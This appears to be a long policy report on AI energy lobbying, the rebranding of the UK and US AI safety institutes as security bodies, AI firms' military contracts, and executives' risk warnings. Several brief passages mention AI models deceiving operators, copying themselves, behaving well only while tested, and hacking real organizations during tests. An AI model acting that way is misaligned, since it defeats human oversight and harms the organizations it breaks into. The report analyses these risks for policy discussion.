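In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused OpenAI of trying to become so entangled with the government that officials would have to rescue it. She was right about the tax credit, but she overstated OpenAI's request for loan guarantees and grants. She wrote that these could prop up its data centers, while the October letter sought them for manufacturers and suppliers. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), in *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, reported that the White House never replied to her questions.

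Calling AI a strategic national project can also lead the government to ask for a stake in it. In 2024 OpenAI described privately funded energy projects as "strategic national assets". By June 2026 Trump was hinting that he might favor public stakes in the leading AI companies, an idea Senator Bernie Sanders had also proposed. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

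### The argument outside Washington

The race with China is a harder argument to make to people who live near a proposed data center. The whole country would share any American advantage, but the neighbors would have to live with the construction and may fear higher electricity bills. By OpenAI's own figures, its model 5 GW campus would cover 30 million square feet, slightly more than a square mile, but permanently employ only 4,000 people. At $100 billion, that is $25 million of investment per permanent job on the site. OpenAI also estimates that the campus would support 31,000 to 49,000 jobs in a state once it is running, but this includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages.

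The companies anticipated some local objections. Anthropic wanted developers rather than ordinary customers to pay for new transmission lines. OpenAI promised to cut its consumption when grid demand peaked and to build some of its own power supply. These commitments address residents' worries far better than a comparison with China does. Using federal land, however, would bypass local objections by taking the decision away from local governments, which could easily make residents angrier.

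The argument persisted in Washington. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *America has the chips. Here's what it's missing in race with China* claimed that whichever country generated the most reliable electricity fastest would train the most powerful models. It also wrongly claimed that China had no permitting or environmental constraints. According to Anthropic's report, Chinese projects need numerous permits, as American ones do, but officials there grant them much faster.

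Investors were less sure that the data centers would be built. Worry about new obstacles after the 2026 midterms had reportedly helped cool their interest in OpenAI's latest funding round. After two years of warnings about China, it was still unclear whether American voters would accept the construction.

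## From AI safety to AI security

OpenAI and Anthropic left the risk of losing control of AI out of their main energy proposals in 2025. Britain and the United States also dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes that year. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both bodies test frontier developers' models, so if their remits also narrowed, the two governments may have stopped checking for some of the dangers that company leaders warned about in 2023.

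### Two words for overlapping dangers

People who work on AI usually use "safety" for harm that comes from a system itself, such as a malfunction or a loss of control, and "security" for harm that hostile people or states cause. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the UK government similarly separated misuse by a "bad actor" from loss of control.

Catastrophic misuse is both a safety problem and a security problem. If a chatbot teaches a terrorist to grow a pathogen, the terrorist is a security threat, and the developer has failed at safety by not making the chatbot refuse. Loss of control can also become a security problem, because an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers without instructions can do the same damage as a human hacker. Bias is harder to treat as a security problem, because nobody has attacked anything when a model ranks women's job applications lower than men's. An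 institute that deals only with security can therefore leave bias to others.

### The British institute

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the new body a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They wrote that both safety and security were in scope, and expected its first tests to cover four areas:

- whether models could help malicious people with cybercrime, biological or chemical weapons, or disinformation;
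- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and harm to democracy;
- whether attackers could break a model's safeguards or steal the model;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and the announcement did not mention loss of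 control.

Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included bias and discrimination in one of its four areas. Kraus calls the change "backpedaling". Kyle may have been right about what the staff did, since the plan listed only what early tests would "likely" cover. Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programs in his department were dealing with bias.

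Kyle restored loss of control to both documents. Citing an international report led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said the country must not ignore this. The institute kept the subject, but Kyle treated it as a future problem, whereas in 2023 it had been one of four areas for early testing.

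Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's talk of helping to "unleash AI and grow the economy" sounded much like what the Americans had been saying in Paris. Kyle had probably planned the change before Vance spoke, since three days is very little time to arrange the new team with the Home Office and the separate agreement with Anthropic that he announced alongside it. The timing suggests that he wanted to please Washington, and he could have had the new American administration in mind even before the speech.

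### The American institute

Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used the word "safety" freely. In May 2024, on the day the Seoul summit began, the U.S. Department of Commerce published her strategy for the US AI Safety Institute and announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes. The US institute later signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to do joint research on measuring and reducing safety risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies' models. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, was already presenting this work as good for business. In the announcement by NIST, the institute's parent agency, she said safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".

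The institute's future looked doubtful after Trump took office. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting it in mass firings of probationary employees, who made up most of its staff because the institute was so new. Nobody from the institute had been invited to the Paris summit.

Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name on June 3, 2025, according to the emailed copy of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards". He objected to what he thought Biden's officials had done in the name of national security, but he kept national security as the reason for testing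 models.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* changed the body's duties as well as its name. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would examine rival countries' AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) and foreign influence, and assess the state of international competition in AI. It would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which meant helping to protect the companies it tested.

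| Subject | UK plan, 2023 | UK announcements, February 2025 | US statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | One of the planned test subjects | Left to other programs | Not mentioned |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Planned test subject | Main focus, with crime added | Main focus |
| Loss of control | Planned test subject | Missing on February 14, raised as a future risk on February 24 | Not mentioned |
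| Foreign models | No separate duty | Test models "wherever they come from" | Test rivals' models for backdoors and influence |

Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called it a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the institute's "core mission" had survived and credited bipartisan support. MacKenzie has a point about testing for weapons and cyberattacks, which remained part of the government's work, but Carvao is right about the rest, because opposing foreign regulation does not make models safer.

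In May 2026, NIST took "Safety Institute" out of the name of the institute's research consortium, which more than 280 organizations had joined. It asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the consortium's new aims, which include promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop described the new direction as "continuing the trend away from safety" and traced it to a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan.

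The consortium's work is less partisan than that sounds. One of its six groups restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another, run with the intelligence agencies' research arm, looks for ways to reduce misinformation and flawed reasoning in language models that intelligence analysts use. The Action Plan had recommended deleting misinformation from NIST's general guidance on AI risk, as Kraus notes, but the consortium still studies it for intelligence work.

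### What the institutes did next

The British institute's work went beyond the list Kyle gave in Munich. Its website, under the name AI Security Institute, features a study published in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. The 2023 plan had included persuasion both as a tool for malicious people and as a harm to society. The institute also compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models, and found that two recent Chinese open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

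These studies don't directly test whether a model would escape its operators' control. Better evidence that Britain kept working on that danger comes from October 2026, after several cases in which frontier models hacked real organizations during tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would work with the country's cybersecurity agency on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to protect organizations from "loss-of-control" risks, which had been the central safety worry of 2023. The amendments would include rules on reporting serious incidents and near misses.

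The United States offers less reassurance, because neither Lutnick's statement nor the list of consortium groups mentions loss of control. American tests for hacking ability are still relevant, since a model would probably need such skills to escape, but they show what a model can do when asked, not what it would try on its own. Trump's Action Plan, released seven weeks after the renaming, did recommend research on controlling AI systems, so the administration had not rejected the subject.

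Treating AI models as national security assets also made it harder for allies to test them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. That month the British institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Infosecurity Magazine says the Trump administration blocked all foreign testers, but The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. In October Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute gets them through voluntary agreements, so it has little recourse if a company or the White House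 refuses.

### What the companies called it

Companies adopted the word "security" much less thoroughly than governments did. OpenAI's website used "safe" and related words more often in 2025 than in 2023, and Anthropic still wrote about safety research and catastrophic risk when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Company leaders seem to have changed their wording mostly when speaking alongside governments.

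In February 2025, for example, Amodei contributed a quotation to Britain's announcement of the renamed institute three days after warning about loss of control in his statement on the Paris summit. In the quotation, he talked about using Claude to improve public services and about working with the institute "to ensure secure deployment". This was a short quotation in a government press release, and Anthropic had just signed an agreement with that government, so it doesn't show that he had stopped worrying about loss of control.

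The companies kept working with the institutes after they were renamed. Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement with the British institute under its new name. OpenAI favored federal testing both before and after the American institute was renamed, and both times it argued against state rules. OpenAI seems to have cared less about the institute's name than about the chance to deal with one federal body instead of many states.

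### What "safety" means in official texts

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words occur near "safety" in official AI documents from the European Union, the United States and China. The documents date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act and Biden's 2023 executive order. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window through each text, counting some phrases as single words, and scored pairs of words by how much more often they shared a window than chance would predict. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 means the two words always occur together.

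For example, suppose "safety" appears in 10 percent of windows and "robustness" in 5 percent. By chance they would share 0.5 percent of windows. If they actually share 2 percent, that is four times as many, and the score is:

ln(4) ÷ −ln(0.02) ≈ 0.35

| Place | Words most closely tied to "safety", with scores |
|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) |
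| United States | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation (0.225) |
| China | stability (0.242), testing (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) |

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security." Guo and Zhang conclude that governments in Europe, the United States and China use the same vocabulary for different things. In Europe it describes a product that needs certifying, in the United States a system that needs to perform well, and in China a matter of social order. They also claim that the governments lack a shared object to regulate. Patterns in which words appear near each other can't establish this, because two governments could write about the same model in very different language.

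The study shows that American officials wrote about safety largely as a matter of engineering. "Security" was not among the five words closest to "safety" in the American texts. But Guo and Zhang combined documents from the Biden and Trump years, so they can't show whether the meaning shifted when the institute changed its name. They also looked only at governments, so their scores are not evidence of what Altman or Amodei meant by "safety".

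### Is "security" a better word?

The practical argument for "security" is that it kept the institutes from being shut down. Republicans such as Ted Cruz associated "safety" with censorship, so an American institute with that word in its name was an easy target for people who wanted to cut it. But few politicians in either party want to stop the government from testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent. In his letter to the committee, Kyle claimed that the new name also brought the British institute "into line with public expectations".

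The word "security" also suits the dangers that testers can measure best. A tester can give a model a set of security flaws and count how many it exploits. It is much harder to measure whether a model would deceive its operators, partly because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. Governments also have an advantage in testing for weapons risks, because they have classified knowledge that companies lack.

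A body that tests only for "demonstrable" risks may find out about new ones too late. The British institute's original purpose was to avoid surprise, which means looking for dangers before anyone has demonstrated them. In 2023 loss of control was mostly a prediction. By late 2026 there were real incidents to study, but people had already suffered break-ins. The loss of work on bias also matters to the people affected, whether or not bias has anything to do with extinction. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes criticism of the British change from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

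Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, make a more radical criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They think AI companies and "AI safety" organizations had already stripped the word "safety" of its engineering meaning, so they don't want to return to the old vocabulary. To an engineer, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and someone has to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable. Their example is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, equal to the ordinary risks of daily life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. In a country of 340 million people, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year, so setting it is a political choice as well as a technical one.

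Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now make both the estimate and the decision. Nobody has set an agreed limit on acceptable risk for AI, and developers instead say that the United States must adopt the technology quickly to stay ahead of China. This makes any harm from an unreliable system seem small compared with the harm of losing the race. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the United States developed its nuclear safety standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry alone is no reason to abandon such standards. They also think that abandoning the standards would weaken the country, because an enemy could exploit flaws in AI systems built into its defenses.

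Some official language supports them. At its 2025 summit, according to Kraus, NATO published a plan to "win the technology adoption race" that accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" as part of adopting technology quickly. But NATO was talking about procurement and paperwork, and did not say it would accept more deaths.

Khlaaf and Myers West treat "existential" risk as another pretext for rushing AI into use. That is a reasonable objection to Amodei's entente strategy, which calls for building AI quickly, but it doesn't apply to people who fear extinction and want companies to slow down or stop.

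They are most persuasive about unreliable systems in military use. If an AI system misidentifies a target and soldiers act on it, people die even though no enemy attacked or misused the system. An institute that tests models mainly for what terrorists, hackers and foreign governments could do with them might never look for such failures.

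## Why AI companies said they would work with the military

Most leading American AI developers were already offering their models to the armed forces by the time Britain and the United States renamed their AI institutes in 2025. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta still banned military use of their models, and Google promised not to build AI weapons. By July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The companies gave several reasons for the change.

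### OpenAI drops its ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), the new version did not mention the military. It barred users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Washington Times (2025) overstated the change when it wrote that OpenAI had also erased its ban on weapons development.

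OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He then said it wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller statement quoted by the trade publication Army Technology, OpenAI said "it was not clear" whether its old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects. That justified an exception for cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole ban on military uses, which also allowed logistics, planning and intelligence work.

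Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems that direct it.

Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that OpenAI was seeking military customers by October. On October 24, the day Biden's White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should keep leading in AI, and that AI could help them protect people, "deter adversaries" and even prevent wars. Its policies still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and its staff would review each proposed use. Its examples were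 mild: logistics, translation, and studying how to reduce civilian harm.

### Meta and Anthropic in election week

Anthropic had begun to loosen its rules by June 2024. It said in a post that it had written exceptions into its contracts to let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples included exposing covert influence campaigns and warning of military activity early, to give diplomats time to prevent it. Anthropic still banned using Claude to design or use weapons, or for disinformation campaigns, censorship or malicious cyber operations.

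Meta went further on November 4, the day before the presidential election. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that Meta was making its Llama models available to American defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Gizmodo noted that this departed from Meta's acceptable use policy. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave harmless examples, such as helping technicians diagnose faults in aircraft, but he also wrote that Scale AI was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". He named no forbidden military use, but wrote that countries should follow international law and a declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had signed.

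Three days later, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) explains that the service was cleared for data up to one level below top secret. The agencies would use Claude to find patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and prepare for urgent operations. Anthropic presented this as responsible use of AI, and its bans from June still applied.

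### Anduril, Google and the Pentagon's awards

On December 4, 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership to improve systems that defend American and allied troops against drones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into defense. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that the models could quickly combine information and reduce human operators' workload. In their joint announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), they cited an "accelerating race between the United States and China". Altman's quotation in the announcement said the work would help protect American military personnel, and did not mention China.

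On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had published the list in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that companies were competing for AI leadership in a more complicated world and that democracies should lead. They said freedom, equality and respect for human rights should guide AI, almost the same values OpenAI had named in October. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but its principles no longer ruled out any particular application.

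In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a one-year contract worth up to $200 million, the company's first formal contract with the Pentagon according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. The possible uses ranged from military healthcare to cyber defense. McKay, in *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government*, quotes the Pentagon as wanting prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", the latter meaning office and administrative work. OpenAI said its usage policies would still apply. In July the department announced agreements with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's contracts never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Trump administration had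 renamed the Defense Department by then.)

### The claim that democracies must lead

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all made this argument. Amodei's entente strategy, in which democracies use a lead in AI to build stronger militaries, is also based on it. In his 2026 statement, Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic opponents. In 2023, AI leaders had mostly used "existential" to describe the danger of AI itself.

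Anthropic's conduct fits the argument best. Amodei wrote that the company had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Meta's conduct fits it worst, because anyone can download Llama, so releasing it gives the American military no model that the Chinese military lacks. Gizmodo linked the November announcement to news that China had adapted a Llama model for military use. Clegg answered that the world would settle on some open standard anyway and that it should be an American one, which may be a good reason to release Llama but doesn't change who can use it.

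OpenAI was also less strict about which governments it dealt with than its language suggests. Seven weeks after the Anduril announcement, it named an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, among the first investors in Stargate. Some employees pointed out in an internal debate about Anduril that the United States supplies weapons to authoritarian allies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*.

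Even if democracies should lead, an elected government can use AI undemocratically. Amodei gave the example that officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, then use AI to assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and argue that letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable is a feature of autocracies. This is a good objection to deploying systems before anyone outside the company has agreed how reliable they must be, but a weaker one to the Anduril project, because elected officials had long accepted that soldiers should shoot down drones.

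### Defense and offense

OpenAI's leaders defended the Anduril partnership to employees by saying that it covered only defensive systems. The distinction between defensive and offensive systems has some moral force, because people who would refuse to help bomb a city might gladly help stop a drone from killing soldiers in their barracks.

The announcement was less clear about the limits. In the text reprinted by ASDNews, the two companies said American forces faced threats from new unmanned systems and "legacy manned platforms", meaning older aircraft with people in them. They said the partnership was meant to protect against drones "and other aerial devices". That wording could include piloted aircraft, in which case the software might help kill the pilots.

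OpenAI's policy six weeks earlier had prohibited destroying property, which shooting down even an empty drone does. The company could reply that its model would only interpret data while Anduril's system did the shooting, but in January Suchman had called this separation between a weapon and its command system disingenuous. A reliable defense also makes it safer for an army to attack, so a defensive product can have offensive effects without anyone misusing it.

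The other agreements weren't limited to defensive uses. Scale AI was adapting Llama to find enemies' weaknesses, and the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's prototypes for "warfighting". By February 2026, according to Amodei, defense agencies were using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations. He called partly autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) still gave foreign intelligence analysis as the only example of a use the company might permit. Anthropic also said there that its ban on the design or use of weapons remained, and that it could tailor contracts to a customer's mission. Helping to plan an operation may not count as using a weapon, but the page gave little indication of how widely the military used Claude.

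### The claim that taking part gives influence

Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, told a conference in June 2025 that "part of doing it safely and responsibly means we have to partner with government", The Washington Times reported. OpenAI had made a similar claim in October 2024, saying that American companies could help set the norms for using AI safely in national security. The idea is that the military will buy from careless companies if careful ones refuse.

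A company has this kind of influence only if it can set conditions, find out whether customers keep to them, and refuse to continue if they don't. Anthropic's published rules meet the first requirement fairly well. When Anthropic decides whether to adjust its limits for an agency, it considers how independent the agency's oversight is and whether the agency will keep talking to the company. Finding out whether an agency keeps to the conditions is much harder on a classified network. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, so any influence it had came from its contracts and technical advice. Meta has the least influence, because it can't monitor or switch off a copy of Llama that someone else runs.

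In early 2026, the Pentagon asked for the right to use companies' models for "all lawful uses". When OpenAI joined Genai.mil, the Pentagon's AI program, this condition prevented it from restricting uses that it or its employees found unacceptable, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Anthropic refused similar terms and lost federal business as a result. OpenAI later secured restrictions in a separate agreement for classified work. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

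So companies had some influence over the terms, at least while the government badly wanted their models. But by July 2026 OpenAI also supported laws to restrict the riskiest military uses, saying companies should inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Unlike a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, a law would also bind careless competitors.

### Duty to the country

Clegg made the patriotic argument most openly. He wrote that "as an American company", Meta owed much of its success to the country's entrepreneurial spirit and democratic values, and that it wanted to "play its part" in keeping America and its closest allies safe. The Decoder quotes Altman telling employees that OpenAI was proud to help protect people who risk their lives for the country.

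A sense of duty may explain why a company helps its government, but it doesn't determine what limits the company sets. Anthropic supported military work as strongly as anyone but refused to allow two uses. Meta set far fewer limits. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* notes that Meta offered similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so it evidently felt a duty to an alliance as well as to one country. The argument from duty is also less persuasive to Google DeepMind's staff in London, many of whom aren't American.

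Meta had a business reason to sound patriotic that week. Fortune (2024) read Clegg's post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Congress might restrict open models if it came to believe that Llama helped the Chinese military. A list of American defense contractors using Llama was a good answer to that concern, whether or not Clegg's patriotism was sincere.

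### Employees' objections

In 2018, employees' protests led Google to let its drone-footage contract lapse and to write its weapons pledge. In 2024, Google DeepMind employees signed a letter protesting the company's work for military organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Google still dropped the pledge in February 2025.

OpenAI employees objected within hours of the Anduril announcement, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*. They asked how the company would prevent its technology from being used against piloted aircraft or for other military purposes. One employee accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about the company's reputation. Some employees supported the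 deal. The company's leaders replied that the work was defensive, that democratic governments needed the best technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. They did not explain in these replies how OpenAI would keep its technology limited to defensive uses.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon caused more trouble among its staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, resigned on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it. According to a CNN report carried by the television station KQ2, another employee said many colleagues accepted the need to support the government against China but thought the company had rushed the deal.

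This time OpenAI changed the contract. Within days, it published an addition in which the department agreed that the ban on domestic surveillance covered deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from private companies. Public criticism probably contributed, along with pressure from staff. Still, employees who objected to a specific term seem to have achieved more than those who objected to military work in general.

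### How much the contracts were worth

The direct payments were small for most of these companies. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year. The whole $200 million, if earned within a year, would be 2 percent of that. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year by August, so the same amount would be under 4 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so it would be less than 0.06 percent. xAI earned much less than the others, so the award could have mattered more to it.

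Amodei's figures also suggest that Anthropic wanted more than revenue. He estimated that the company gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing Chinese-linked customers, though he did not say over what period. If he is right, Anthropic lost more than its Pentagon agreement could bring in.

A first contract can lead to much larger ones, however. Transformer reports that Palantir won defense contracts worth up to $10 billion, and that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The four awards of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, about as much as the entire 2021 request. Pentagon work could also help a company with permits, export rules and security clearances, and it signaled to cautious business customers that a model was secure. The hope of future income therefore probably mattered more than payment for these particular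 agreements. Even that motive is uncertain for Meta, because it gives Llama away. Meta later took on a larger military project, working with Anduril on wearable devices for soldiers. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) called this the largest effort of its kind.

### What happened before the election

OpenAI lifted its ban on military use ten months before Trump won the election. Anthropic's intelligence exception, OpenAI's October statement and Meta's announcement also came before the result. Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership two days after the vote, but they must have negotiated it earlier. Only the Anduril deal, Google's change and the Pentagon's awards clearly date from after the election.

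The companies therefore can't have started this to adapt to Trump. They might have been adapting to Washington more generally, since Biden's officials also wanted the military to adopt AI and OpenAI timed its October statement to Biden's memorandum. OpenAI's tone did harden after the election. It named no rival country in October, but in December it warned about losing a race with China. However, it wrote the December announcement with Anduril, an arms company that would probably have used such language under either president.

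In its 2026 principles, OpenAI attributed its new approach to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and "the global threat environment". This explanation, based on changed beliefs, is partly plausible because better models are more useful to soldiers and analysts. But in January 2024, OpenAI had attributed the change to clearer wording and a few cybersecurity projects. A leader who still feared extinction could also have approved all these agreements. Amodei approved such agreements while warning about loss of control, so military work is poor evidence that anyone had stopped worrying.

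The commercial explanation fits the order of events better, because OpenAI changed its rules, looked for military customers and then signed contracts. The argument for military AI was also much older than these deals. Transformer notes that Mark Esper, Trump's first-term defense secretary, cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he urged technology companies to work with the military. But OpenAI, Meta and Google kept written limits on military work despite such appeals, until all three removed or loosened them within a 13-month period.

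## Warnings that continued after 2024

Several AI leaders kept warning about their technology while they signed military contracts and asked the federal government for help getting electricity. Their statements on podcasts and in their own writing help show whether they had come to think AI was safe or had only adapted their message to officials and investors.

The table lists risk statements from February 2025 to April 2026. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported Amodei's September answer, Pichai's remark and Musk's July comment. The Future of Life Institute collected Hassabis's two statements, and Fortune (2026) covered Musk's court testimony.

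| Date | Speaker | Statement | Setting and audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Musk | 20 percent chance of human "annihilation" | Podcast, general public |
| April 2025 | Altman | Self-improving models could lead to "some sort of loss of control" | On-stage interview at TED |
| April 2025 | Hassabis | AI "could also be terribly destructive" | Interview with TIME |
| First half of 2025 | Hassabis | Deception by AI is "incredibly dangerous" | Video interview |
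| June 2025 | Pichai | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Lex Fridman's podcast |
| July 2025 | Musk | AI will "most likely" be good, but if not he would like to be alive to see it | After xAI released Grok 4 |
| July 2025 | Altman | "no one knows what happens next" | Theo Von's podcast, general public |
| September 17, 2025 | Amodei | 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" | On-stage interview at a Washington conference |
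| November 6, 2025 | OpenAI | The risks of superintelligent systems are "potentially catastrophic" | Post on the company's website |
| January 26, 2026 | Amodei | "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" | Personal essay, public and policymakers |
| April 28, 2026 | Musk | "We don't want to have a 'Terminator' outcome" | Sworn testimony to a jury |

### Answers and chosen subjects

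Most of these statements come from interviews. When an interviewer asks about extinction, the answer shows what the speaker believes, or is willing to admit, but it is weak evidence of whether he would have raised the subject unprompted. The number of statements also depends on how often interviewers ask. If they asked an executive about extinction five times in 2023 and 15 times in 2025, he could triple his warnings without being any more inclined to give them.

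An essay or opening statement is better evidence of emphasis than an answer to a question, because the author chooses the subject. Altman's omission of safety from his spoken opening statement to the Senate therefore matters more than his discussion of it at TED, where Chris Anderson asked him about it. Answers can be better evidence of belief because speakers have less time to polish them, but speakers can also dodge the question, as Altman did in 2023 when Senator Blumenthal asked him about his biggest nightmare and he talked about jobs.

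By this standard, OpenAI's post and Amodei's essay are the most informative entries in the table.

### Amodei's estimate and his essay

At the September 2025 conference, an Axios interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well". According to Axios, he had given 25 percent before, so this estimate is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

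Amodei's figure covers any outcome in which things go very badly, not only extinction. That could include dictatorship or mass unemployment, both of which he worries about. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set his figure beside Musk's 20 percent and a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher. This comparison doesn't show that Amodei is the most pessimistic of the three.

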